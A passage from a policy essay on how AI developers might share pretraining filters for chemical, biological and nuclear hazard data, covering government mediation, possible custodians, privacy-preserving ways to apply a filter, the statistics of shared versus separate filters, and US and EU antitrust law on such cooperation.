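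The restrictions on Anthropic show why companies might worry. President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary government vetting of advanced models before release. Ten days later, the administration told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled them for all customers to comply. The Commerce Department cleared the way for their return around the start of July (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*). The public reports don't show that Anthropic was punished for anything it had volunteered, but it had been helping US agencies test for vulnerabilities, and this cooperation didn't protect it from the sudden order.

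Keeping the go-between separate from any agency that can punish companies could reduce this fear. CAISI is a standards and testing body, which helps, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose permission Anthropic needed to bring its models back. A promise not to use shared information for enforcement would be more reassuring if it were legally binding.

It is also uncertain how well governments could protect the data. The NNSA is used to guarding nuclear secrets, and its work with Claude took place on top secret systems. But a US official told the Associated Press that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems, and Senator Mark Warner had earlier said that it broke into almost all of them within hours. The test was authorised and gave the government a chance to fix the flaws, but it also suggests that storing labelled hazard data on a classified network wouldn't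 be enough to keep it safe.

The law might also require a government to release some of the information. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026) asked for clearer guidance on when agencies may have to disclose sensitive information that companies gave them voluntarily. Disclosure laws usually have exceptions for various kinds of secrets, but a company's lawyers would want to know in advance that an exception covered its filter.

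The weakest part of the case for government mediation is the assumption that governments will stay involved. On 27 February 2026, the Trump administration ordered all US agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (Associated Press, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech over AI safety*, 2026). The dispute was about limits on military use of Claude, not the nuclear classifier, but it still put the partnership in doubt. An NNSA spokesperson said the Department of Energy had begun reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of its technology (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026). The outcome of that review for the nuclear work isn't public.

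CAISI's relationship with Anthropic has been more durable. In May 2026 a spokesperson described the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But CAISI had renegotiated both agreements to match the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A later administration could change the priorities again.

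An agency's other goals may also make companies hesitate. The NNSA has asked AI developers and others to help it develop nuclear weapons faster as well as prevent their spread. These aims don't necessarily conflict, since a country that builds nuclear weapons has reason to keep the knowledge from others. But a foreign developer, or a company whose staff object to weapons work, might not want to send such an agency its data.

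These risks are a reason to prefer contributions that remain useful if the government withdraws. Anthropic can keep running its nuclear classifier without the NNSA, although the indicators may gradually go out of date. If the NNSA had offered a scoring service on its own computers, a political dispute could have suddenly ended it.

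## Who should hold shared hazard data and filters?

Developers that want to keep dangerous biology out of their training data often have to guess what to remove. Experts have not produced guidance on which data is risky, according to Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). A custodian, a body that holds shared hazard data or filters and decides who may use them, could give every developer the same expert help. A government could be the custodian, but a political dispute might end its involvement. An industry body or an independent non-profit could also fill the role, or developers could publish their hazard data and filters without a custodian.

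### The case for a central custodian

The argument for a single custodian is that one body could meet four needs. Labelled hazard data is expensive, so developers should pay for it once between them. Each extra copy makes a leak more likely, so there should be few copies. Small developers can't vet one another, so someone should do it for all of them. Filters go out of date, so someone has to keep updating them.

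Developers could save on labeling without a central custodian. Three developers, for example, could each label one kind of hazard and swap the results. A custodian would mainly add consistency, since one team working from one set of guidelines should produce fewer contradictory labels than three teams would.

The argument about leaks depends on the alternative. Suppose that any organisation storing the data has a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year (an invented figure), and that ten developers want to use it:

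ten full copies: chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

one copy, held by a custodian: chance of a leak = 2%

A custodian is much safer than ten developers swapping copies, but no safer than ten developers who share nothing. If each developer holds a different tenth of the data, the expected loss is 10 × 2% × one tenth, or 2% a year, the same as for the custodian. But the custodian would lose everything at once. It would also attract more determined attackers, and if the developers kept their originals, it would add another copy.

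The argument about vetting is stronger. Thirty developers exchanging data directly would have to assess 435 pairings (30 × 29 ÷ 2), while a custodian would have to check only 30 applicants. A university group also has no good way of telling whether a start-up in another country is what it claims to be. With a custodian, though, a single mistaken admission could expose everyone's data.

Updates matter less for pretraining filters than for other kinds of screening. A company that makes DNA to order can check each new order against the latest list of hazards. A pretraining filter runs once per model, so an update protects only models that developers haven't trained yet.

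Labelled hazard data is expensive to make and dangerous to copy, so there is a good case for having a custodian hold it. The case is much weaker for labelling guidelines and overall test results, which developers could often publish instead.

### Four possible holders

The ratings below are judgements.

| Holder | Security | Expertise | Neutrality | Reach to open-weight developers | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
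| Industry body | Good, though its members are rivals | Strong on training data, weaker on weapons | Weak, since the largest companies run it | Poor so far | Steady while members see a benefit |
| Government institute | Strong, with access to classified systems | Best on nuclear weapons, mixed elsewhere | Depends on the government of the day | Fair at home, poor abroad | Public money, exposed to politics |
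| Independent non-profit | It would have to build this | It would have to hire or borrow experts | Potentially the best | Potentially good, including abroad | Difficult without an endowment |
| No custodian, open release | None after release | Whatever the publisher has | No gatekeeper to be biased | Complete | Cheap, but nobody is paid to update it |

Gene synthesis offers a precedent for an industry body. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium introduced screening measures in 2009, a year before the US health department issued recommendations, according to EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025). *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) reports that the consortium's members voluntarily monitor an estimated 80% of the world's DNA synthesis. But a customer who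 wants to avoid screening can go to a non-member, and the paper notes that chatbots suggest doing so.

The Frontier Model Forum has the same problem, because the strongest open-weight models come from companies outside it. The Forum plans to host safety tools, but its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) advises companies not to share specific training data even with trusted networks, with a possible exception for private test datasets. If the Forum treated labelled hazard data the same way, it could distribute almost none of it.

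An industry custodian would also have to check the companies that fund it. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) argue that whoever enforces data rules should neither be hostile to scientists nor fund them, and they consider complete self-regulation unsuitable for pathogen data. A framework for handling hazardous research from RAND, a US research institute, also accepts that self-regulation can fall short and adds an independent reviewer (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025, *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity*).

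Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent public body, the Pathogen Data Board, to write the rules. The board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, would sort new pathogen data into five levels. The lowest would cover the vast majority of biological data and carry no restrictions. The highest would cover data about changes that make a potential pandemic virus spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity. The proposal covers only newly created data, which would be a serious gap for text filters because much of the text they screen for has been on the web for years.

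US government laboratories could probably run such a system. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) reports that staff at national laboratories were confident they could host even very large biological models and vet the users. But interviewees warned that foreign users might find it hard to take part in a platform run by the US government. One said some scientists might not want to identify themselves, for fear that their research interests would make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

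A non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), already does similar work on a small scale. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a study in which researchers used AI tools to redesign proteins such as ricin so that they got past DNA companies' screening systems. The researchers gave IBBIS the sensitive data and code. Scientists who want access must tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do, and a committee of experts reviews each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes non-disclosure terms. If IBBIS closes, another trusted organisation takes over.

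IBBIS holds material from only one research project, so this doesn't show that a non-profit could serve developers during large training runs. Larger platforms are still being planned. CEPI, which funds vaccine development, plans one with access tiered by how dangerous the data or tool is. NTI, the security non-profit that published Carter and Butchello's framework, plans to build a demonstration platform with partners.

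Funding is the biggest difficulty for a non-profit. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep its programme running permanently. If a filter custodian cost $3 million a year to run (an invented figure, though close to the Frontier Model Forum's annual revenue), an endowment that paid out 4% a year would need to be $75 million. Annual fees from developers would be easier to raise, but a large company could then threaten to stop paying if it disliked one of the custodian's decisions.

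Open release needs no endowment, reaches everyone, and would let outsiders check the filter for political censorship. But it can't be undone. Carter and Butchello point out that once every part of a model is public, some version of it will probably always be available, and the same applies to a set of hazardous documents.

An independent non-profit seems best placed to hold hazard data drawn from published biology and chemistry, and it could borrow experts from governments. Nuclear labels that depend on classified knowledge could stay with the agencies that already guard that knowledge. Methods, guidelines and harmless stand-ins for the hazard data could remain public, as much of *Deep Ignorance* is.

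### Using a filter without receiving the hazard data

A developer can benefit from a custodian's labelled documents without receiving them. Suppose the developer's corpus contains a web page with instructions for growing a dangerous virus. There are at least four ways to decide whether to remove the page while keeping the custodian's data secret.

The simplest arrangement is a scoring service. The developer's own blocklist flags a page, and the developer sends it to the custodian, whose classifier scores it and returns "keep" or "remove". The developer sees only the decision, but the custodian sees the page and knows who sent it, so a company that wants to hide what it trains on would dislike this. The service would also be hard to police. A custodian would normally limit the number of requests so that nobody could use the service to sort the whole web by hazard. But the O'Brien team's blocklist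 flagged about 35 million documents, so a limit low enough to stop an attacker might also stop an honest developer.

SecureDNA, a free system, screens DNA orders without letting the operator of its hazard database read the orders or the list of hazards. Baum and colleagues explain that the DNA manufacturer splits each order into short overlapping pieces and scrambles them with the help of several servers. Each server holds part of a secret key, and none can read the pieces. The system then looks for exact matches in a database of hazards scrambled the same way.

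A similar system could find known documents or blocklist phrases in a corpus, much as technology companies already match fingerprints of abuse and terrorist material. Baum and colleagues estimate that $50,000 of central hardware could screen several trillion DNA letters a year, so screening text might be affordable. But exact matching would miss a translation or a thorough paraphrase of the virus page, which a classifier might catch.

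Another option is to send the developer a sealed classifier. The custodian encrypts the weights so that only a protected part of the developer's chip can unlock them. The classifier scores each page inside that protected area and releases only its decision, so the developer never sees the weights and doesn't have to show the custodian its pages. Ordinary encrypted software wouldn't be enough, because it has to decrypt the weights to use them and the computer's owner could copy them then. Outsiders can also check which version of a sealed model is running. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft cloud service that lets them do this for language models.

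Sealing protects the weights better than it protects what the classifier has learned. A developer could run millions of documents through the sealed classifier and train its own classifier on the results. Bloomfield and colleagues propose stricter controls, with secure research environments where scientists bring their code to the data and can't take away the weights of models trained on highly hazardous content. If that rule covered hazard classifiers, a custodian could offer a scoring service but not a sealed copy.

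Developers could also pool what they learn from their documents without pooling the documents, a method called federated learning. The developer's experts label the virus page as hazardous, and the developer trains its copy of a common classifier on it. It then sends the custodian only the resulting changes to the classifier's parameters. The custodian averages the changes from all the developers, usually giving more weight to those with more labels:

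new classifier = old classifier + (n₁ × change₁ + n₂ × change₂ + …) ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + …)

Every participant receives the new classifier's weights, and each developer uses the classifier to score its own corpus. Participants can't read each other's documents, so careless or malicious labels are hard to detect. Changes to the weights can still reveal fragments of the text behind them. Bloomfield and colleagues add that the method needs trust between institutions, compatible systems and an agreement on oversight.

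Pooling only the labels can still reveal which pages are hazardous. If the developer published a fingerprint of the virus page with the label "hazardous", anyone with the same public web crawl could compute the fingerprints of its pages and find the one that matched.

The last method uses a secure enclave, an isolated computing environment whose contents even the machine's operator can't read. The custodian and the developer first check a signed record of the software inside it. The developer then sends in the virus page and the custodian sends in the classifier, both encrypted. The enclave scores the page, gives the developer the decision and erases everything when it shuts down. Neither side sees the other's material. Unlike a sealed classifier, the enclave can run on a third party's computers, and both sides must approve the code.

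This has worked with real secrets. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private safety questions, some of them about CBRN weapons, while keeping the questions hidden from Google and the model hidden from the testers. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes an earlier trial with Anthropic and the UK institute, which used public stand-ins for the model and the questions. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle than computing, and put the extra computing at less than 5%. At that rate, the filtering job that took about 5,600 chip-hours in an earlier example would take up to about 5,900.

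An enclave still requires some trust, because the chip's manufacturer and the cloud company could defeat it by working together. In the Gemini test, the testers knowingly accepted that Google owned the model, ran the cloud and helped verify the enclave, and that they couldn't inspect all of its code. A filter custodian with Google as a client would do better to use another company's cloud. Bloomfield and colleagues also warn that academic researchers don't have easy access to the necessary hardware.

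A small developer that trains on public web pages has little need to keep its data secret and could use an ordinary scoring service. A large company that guards its corpus would probably want an enclave or a sealed classifier. With any of these, the developer learns which of its own documents the filter removed. Someone posing as a developer could therefore submit a copy of the web and use the results to pick out the hazardous pages, so even a custodian that never releases a document has to be careful about whom it serves.

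### One shared filter or several separate ones

If a shared filter misses a document, every developer that relies on it misses the document too. Suppose that three developers build separate filters, each of which misses 5% of hazardous documents. If the misses are independent, so that one filter's mistake tells us nothing about the others, then for any given hazardous document:

chance that at least one model learns it = 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%

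chance that all three models learn it = 0.05³ = 0.0125%

With one shared filter of equal quality, either all three models learn the document or none does, so the chance that at least one learns it and the chance that all three do are both 5%. The total number of misses across the three models is the same as with separate filters. If there are 10,000 hazardous documents, separate filters let about 1,426 into at least one model but only about one into all three, while the shared filter lets the same 500 into every model.

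An attacker who can choose between the models needs only one that has learned the document. If the models are open-weight, the attacker can easily download all three and ask each of them. The shared filter is better against this attacker, who has a 5% chance of finding such a model with a shared filter and a 14.3% chance with separate filters. An attacker who can use only one of the models has a 5% chance either way.

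Separate filters are better when the attacker needs all three models. For example, a novice who can't tell a correct answer from an invented one might trust an answer only if all three models gave it. Separate filters also help after someone discovers a mistake. If one closed model has learned something dangerous, its developer can withdraw it and customers can switch to a model that hasn't. With a shared filter, there may be no safe model to switch to.

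Real filters make correlated mistakes, though. Developers train on much of the same web, and poor scans and documents in unusual languages are hard for any classifier. Filter builders also rely on the same few public sources, such as WMDP. The study that Microsoft describes found this kind of shared weakness in DNA screening, where the redesigned proteins evaded different companies' systems. The researchers then worked with the industry on a fix, which companies adopted widely.

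The table shows how much this matters. Each filter in the table misses 5% of hazardous documents. In the middle rows, some of the missed documents get past all three filters, and the remaining misses are independent.

| Filters | At least one model learns a given document | All three models learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate filters, independent misses | 14.3% | 0.0125% |
| Three separate filters, half of each one's misses common to all | 9.8% | 2.5% |
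| Three separate filters, four-fifths of each one's misses common to all | 7.0% | 4.0% |
| One shared filter | 5% | 5% |

The more the filters' mistakes overlap, the less it matters whether developers share a filter, and the more its quality matters. A shared filter trained on every developer's labels might well miss less than 5%.

Developers could also combine the two approaches by using the shared filter and then a private one. If all the misses were independent, the chance that at least one model learned a document would fall to 5% × 14.3%, or about 0.7%. The gain would be smaller in practice because the filters would miss some of the same documents. The pair would also remove more harmless text, about 2% if each filter wrongly removed 1%. But whenever a private filter caught something the shared one had missed, the developer could tell the custodian, which wouldn't learn of such mistakes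 if everyone used only the shared filter. Small developers that can't afford a second filter would still have the shared one.

### Rules for a custodian

Admission rules should be stricter for those who receive more. Carter and Butchello propose this for biological AI tools, which they sort into four levels of risk. At the highest level, people who want to download a tool would have to document a specific project that needs it. People who only use it online would have to prove their identity, show a link to the scientific community and give a reason. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes a three-tier version inspired by banks' checks on their customers. A filter custodian could similarly offer its scoring service to any identifiable developer and reserve labelled documents for the few whose projects can't work without them.

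Such checks tend to favour established institutions. Carter and Butchello's interviewees worried about newer and poorer organisations, particularly in the Global South, and one wanted a person rather than software to judge the evidence. Developers also need a quick answer, because they can't leave expensive chips idle while a committee deliberates. ImpactCyberTrust, a scheme for sharing cybersecurity research data, sets a review period of about 72 hours for restricted datasets. It also lets data suppliers reject requests for their data. A filter custodian should probably not copy that rule, since a company could use it to shut out a competitor.

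Outsiders should audit both the custodian's security and its decisions. US government guidance suggests that DNA companies periodically test their screening and cybersecurity by simulating attacks, and keep records for at least three years (ASPR). Security reviews can find problems. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) reports a weakness in how the screening system's parts identified one another, which the next version fixed. Auditors of a text filter should also read a sample of what it removes, to check that nobody has quietly added a political topic to the list of hazards.

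The custodian should number every version of a filter and keep the old ones. SecureDNA gives each company a signed, dated record of which version of the hazard database checked its order, and a filter custodian could do the same for each training run. If an auditor later found that version 4 missed documents in Russian, the custodian would know which models were affected and could tell their developers.

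Scientists need a way to challenge the removal of harmless research. Bloomfield and colleagues want clear rules, guaranteed deadlines and appeals to a neutral body, partly because of experience at the US National Institutes of Health, where committees can take months to decide who may use genetic data and their decisions are hard or impossible to appeal. Filters add a difficulty because authors don't know that their papers were removed. The custodian could let authors look up their own work, but limit requests so that nobody could use the service to work out what the filter removes. It should also give reasons for removals. The RAND framework could help with this, since it rates research from 1 to 5 for the probability of harm and for its impact, then combines the two ratings into one of four risk categories.

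An outbreak would put the appeals process under the most pressure. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises this question about the plan for pathogen data. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. Restrictions on a database can be lifted immediately, but a filtered model would need further training on the missing virology.

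The custodian also needs a plan for leaks. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest ways to detect and trace them, including tamper-proof access logs, hidden marks that differ between recipients' copies, and decoys that no legitimate user should open. The custodian would have to keep any fake documents used as decoys out of the classifier's training set, so that the classifier doesn't learn mistakes from them. After a leak, it could cut off the account responsible, issue a new classifier and warn every developer that had used the old one. Developers of open-weight models would need the warning most, because attackers could fine-tune those models on the leaked documents.

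## Does antitrust law allow rivals to share hazard filters?

A custodian would connect companies that compete for the same customers, and agreements between competitors draw antitrust scrutiny. No US court is known to have ruled on sharing a hazard filter. Judging by similar cases, companies could probably pool labelled hazard data lawfully if they were careful about what else they revealed to each other. Binding themselves to one filtering threshold would be legally riskier, and jointly refusing the filter to a rival would be riskier still.

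Most of the 2026 debate about antitrust and AI safety was about agreements between companies to slow down AI development, not agreements to share filters. A joint slowdown means offering customers less, or offering it later, while sharing a filter need not limit what any company sells. Many objections to a joint slowdown don't apply to a shared filter, though some do.

### What the Sherman Act forbids

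The main US law on agreements between competitors is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so courts read the law as banning only unreasonable restraints. Section 1 also applies only to agreements, so a company that builds a strict filter on its own, or keeps its filter to itself, does not violate it.

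Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that courts usually apply one of two tests. They treat a few kinds of conduct, such as fixing prices or dividing up a market, as illegal "per se". The companies then lose once the plaintiff proves the agreement, and can't argue that it was harmless or had a good purpose. Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the "rule of reason". This usually has three steps:

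1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition in some market, for example by raising prices or lowering quality.
2. The companies show that it also benefits competition, for example by making a better product possible.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

The second step is awkward for safety agreements because the benefit must be to competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that companies can't defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI developers would therefore have a stronger defense if they argued that pooling labels gives each of them a cheaper and more accurate filter,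 rather than that it saves lives.

The penalties make company lawyers cautious even when they expect to win. Customers and competitors can sue, and a successful plaintiff receives three times its losses plus legal costs. If an agreement cost customers $20 million (an invented figure), the companies would owe $60 million, and a court could make any one of them pay all of it. Even a successful defense could cost more than the $5 million each company saved by swapping filters in the earlier six-company example.

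### Information, standards and boycotts

Courts usually judge exchanges of information by their effects. They worry most when a few large sellers tell each other about current prices, future output or business plans, because each can then avoid undercutting the others. They are much less suspicious of technical information. The frontier AI market has few sellers, but a label marking a chemistry paper as hazardous would not help them coordinate prices.

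Courts have a mixed view of joint standards. A standard can help customers compare products, but agreeing on one also means, in part, agreeing not to sell products that fail it. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), makers of steel conduit for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential fire-safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court refused to exempt the steel companies from antitrust liability. It said private safety standards can be good for competition if they rest on objective expert judgement and the procedure prevents companies with an economic interest from biasing the result.

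A group boycott is an agreement between companies not to deal with someone, often a competitor. A single company can mostly choose its business partners, but a group has much less freedom. In 1945 the Supreme Court struck down rules of the Associated Press, a newspaper cooperative. The rules stopped members from selling news to non-members and let them obstruct local rivals' applications to join. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the court ruled that a purchasing cooperative's expulsion of a member was not automatically illegal unless the cooperative had market power or controlled something that businesses needed to compete.

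### Three agreements about a filter

Suppose that companies A, B and C sell access to closed models, while D publishes its models' weights and competes with all of them.

In the simplest agreement, companies A, B and C each contribute 5,000 labelled documents to a pool and receive all 15,000. Each still decides whether to filter, which threshold to use, what to train and when to release it. Their customers lose no choices, and all three may end up with better filters. A court would almost certainly judge this agreement by its effects and would probably find it lawful.

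The main danger is that the pool would reveal other information about the companies. Labels give clues about a company's training data, and the timing of its requests could reveal its plans. If company B asks for the nuclear labels by March, the others can guess when B plans to start its next training run. The custodian could reduce both risks by removing any record of who contributed what and by handling requests and deadlines itself, so that the companies never discussed them.

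In a second agreement, A, B and C promise to remove every document that scores above 0.5. A threshold works only with the classifier it was set for, so they would also have to use the same classifier. Without the agreement, A might have chosen 0.9 to keep more virology for drug researchers, and B might have chosen 0.2. After the agreement, a customer who wants a model that knows more virology can't get one from any of the three.

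A court would probably treat the common threshold as a product standard and judge it by its effects, but a plaintiff would call it an agreement not to compete on quality. The companies' obvious defense is that without a binding rule, competition would push them all to filter less. But this closely resembles the engineers' argument that competition leads to unsafe buildings. The companies would have a better case if they showed that customers value a common standard, perhaps because a hospital or a bank can't test a model's hazardous knowledge for itself.

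A recommended threshold would be safer than a binding one because each company could still depart from it. Judging the finished model instead, as suggested earlier for regulators, would leave companies free to compete on how little useful science they lose. A government could also set the threshold. The companies could lobby for this together, because the Supreme Court has held that the Sherman Act does not forbid joint lobbying.

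In a third agreement, A, B and C refuse to let D have the filter, an arrangement that resembles the Associated Press's rules. D would sue, alleging a boycott, and the outcome would depend on how much D needed the filter. At present an open-weight developer can release a model without one, so a court might not consider the filter necessary for competing. That could change if cloud companies or government customers began to accept only models trained on data it had screened. Agreeing on a common threshold while refusing to share the filter would then be especially risky, because A, B and C would have set a standard and denied D the means to meet it.

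The companies could reply that labelled hazard data is dangerous and that D might leak it. This is a legitimate reason to refuse a developer with poor security, but it has little to do with whether D publishes its weights, since publishing a filtered model doesn't publish the labels. A scoring service would let D use the filter without receiving the hazardous documents. Under the third step of the rule of reason, D could point to this service as a less restrictive way to protect the data.

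The assessments in the table are judgements, not settled law.

| Agreement | What each company still decides alone | Likely treatment in a US court | A safer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool labelled hazard data | Whether to filter, how strictly, and when to release | Judged by its effects; probably lawful | A custodian removes clues to each company's corpus and plans |
| Bind everyone to one threshold | When to release, but not how much risky science to keep | Judged by its effects; hard to predict | A recommended threshold, or one that a government sets |
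| Refuse the filter to an open-weight rival | Everything except whether to share with that rival | Possibly illegal outright; hard to defend otherwise | Written security criteria that a custodian applies to every applicant |

The risk rises because each agreement interferes more directly with competition than the one before. The pool leaves every company free to make its own decisions, the threshold takes away one of those decisions, and the refusal targets a competitor. This is another reason for a custodian to decide who is admitted instead of giving contributors a veto.

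### Protection that already exists

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that AI companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests, because existing law offers several routes with different degrees of protection. None of the routes considered here was designed for sharing filters, but a couple suit it fairly well.

The closest precedent is a 2014 statement on cybersecurity by the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce federal antitrust law. Lawyers had been warning companies against sharing information about cyber threats with competitors. The agencies answered that they "do not believe that antitrust is – or should be – a roadblock" to legitimate sharing. They reasoned partly that information about threats is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans. The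 same is true of labelled hazard data. But the statement covers only cybersecurity, and it doesn't stop private plaintiffs or states from suing.

Congress went further with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which the Congressional Research Service describes as a response to companies' need for protection when they share information about threats. The act lets companies exchange certain information about cyber threats, or help each other deal with those threats, for cybersecurity purposes without violating antitrust law.

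The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 expired on 30 September 2025, at the end of its original ten-year term, and Congress then revived it through short extensions (Hunton, *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*). Defense One's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) reported that the House had passed another extension, to 11 December 2026, which President Trump was expected to sign. Under that extension, the law would still be in force in early December but would expire within days. Banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress to renew the protections until 2035 through the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups want cyber threat-sharing law renewed through defense authorization bill*).

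Even if Congress renews it, the act probably covers few hazard filters. It defines a cybersecurity threat as something that endangers computer systems or the information on them. A filter that removes material on biological or nuclear weapons doesn't protect against that kind of threat. The act more plausibly covers a filter that removes hacking material, since a model that can't write exploits is less of a danger to other people's computers. However, developers apply that filter to training data, long before any attack. A list of poisoned documents is more likely to qualify, because whoever planted them was trying to tamper with the developers' own systems. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the act already covers relevant AI research but still recommends an explicit exemption.

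The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research projects by their effects, but it doesn't exempt them from antitrust law. If the participants notify the government, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses. In the earlier example, the companies would owe $20 million instead of $60 million. A court can also order a plaintiff who brings a frivolous case to pay the companies' legal fees.

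Felstead notes that the act's definition of a joint venture includes experiments and the exchange of research information, so a project to build and test a common classifier could qualify. The act excludes agreements that restrict output. A plaintiff could argue that a binding threshold restricts output by limiting what goes into each model, so the threshold would have a weaker claim to the act's protection than the pool. The government publishes a notice naming the participants and describing the project in general terms, but it would not need to publish any labels.

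Companies can also describe a plan to the Department of Justice and ask whether it would object, a procedure called a business review. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. In 2000 the department cleared a plan by the Electric Power Research Institute for energy companies to exchange information about cybersecurity. The institute's rules kept prices and companies' future plans out of the exchange. A filter pool with similar rules would have a decent chance of getting a favourable letter, but the letter would state only the department's current intentions and would not stop anyone else from suing.

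Companies have had less general guidance since December 2024, when the agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines had a "safety zone" for collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of the market. The Frontier Model Forum's six members would almost certainly have exceeded that, but the guidelines also explained how the agencies would analyse larger groups. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chair, voted against the withdrawal. The agencies have since asked for public comments on a replacement, and several research groups, including RAND, urged them to address AI security. They had not issued a replacement by August 2026, and there is no public sign that they have since.

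### Europe

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that have the object or effect of restricting competition. It allows an exception if an agreement meets four conditions: it improves products or promotes technical progress, consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable, and enough competition remains. Companies normally have to judge for themselves whether their agreement qualifies, and they can be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover if they are wrong.

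The three agreements would probably rank in the same order under EU law as in the United States. Felstead quotes the EU's view that joint research is most likely to bring progress when the partners contribute complementary skills or assets. A pool would fit this well if one company labelled chemistry and another biology. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standard is least likely to raise concerns when anyone can help write it, nobody has to follow it, and everyone can get access to it on fair terms. A binding threshold fails the condition that nobody has to follow the standard, and refusing the filter to D fails the access condition. A US exemption wouldn't solve either problem, because EU law applies to agreements that affect competition in Europe even if American companies make them.

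### Whether uncertainty really stops companies

In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, an August 2026 Just Security article, Schnabel and Crane argue that unclear law deters even lawful cooperation. Analyzing antitrust risk takes time and detailed facts, so a researcher who finds a security problem may decide that asking lawyers for permission to call a competitor isn't worth the trouble. A start-up with few lawyers has even more reason to give up. They also note that public-safety justifications do not fare well in antitrust cases, even under the rule of reason.

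The best evidence in the article is Meserole's testimony to Congress for the Frontier Model Forum. He said antitrust law had made the forum's members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it. In a weaker example from Felstead, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 but used only models that were already public, possibly because they feared regulators would object to anything more.

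Companies have reasons to exaggerate the antitrust problem, since blaming the law is easier than admitting they would rather not help a rival. Schnabel and Crane acknowledge that competition and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. They have a stake in the debate because their organisation, the Law Reform Institute, supports the bill described below and advised its sponsors. The Forum's members have exchanged jailbreak collections and other sensitive material under present law, and no company appears to have said publicly that antitrust law stopped it from sharing a pretraining filter.

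The argument that legal procedures are too slow is also weaker for filters. Just Security says that the joint-research act generally won't help because formal contracts don't suit fast-moving security work, and that business reviews often take months. These are serious problems for a researcher who has just discovered a jailbreak, but a filter pool would take months to build anyway, and its participants would need a contract to settle who may hold the hazardous documents. They could notify the government under the joint-research act and request a business review while the custodian was hiring its experts.

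The existing routes can't remove the risk of a private lawsuit. Schnabel and Crane note that uncertainty remained after the 2014 statement, and that Congress passed the cybersecurity exemption 20 months later. They accept that the exemption may not have changed much about what was legal, but think it made the law far clearer. A new exemption could do the same for filter sharing, even if it is already lawful.

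### The Banks and Schiff bill

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed such an exemption on 23 July 2026, and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides sponsored it in the House (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). They presented it mainly as a way to fight Chinese distillation of American models. Its supporters include Google and several industry and safety groups, according to *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026).

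The U.S. Senate bill *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect agreements between companies to exchange "information or assistance" about certain AI security risks, and agreements to delay or limit AI development. To delay or limit development, companies would first have to tell the Department of Justice in writing which risk they were addressing and what they planned to restrict.

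Pooling labelled hazard data fits the bill's rule on information and assistance well, even though the bill doesn't mention filters. The bill defines assistance to include software and data, which covers both classifiers and labels. Its list of risks includes AI that could substantially help someone develop a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon, and it expressly covers risks that arise during training.

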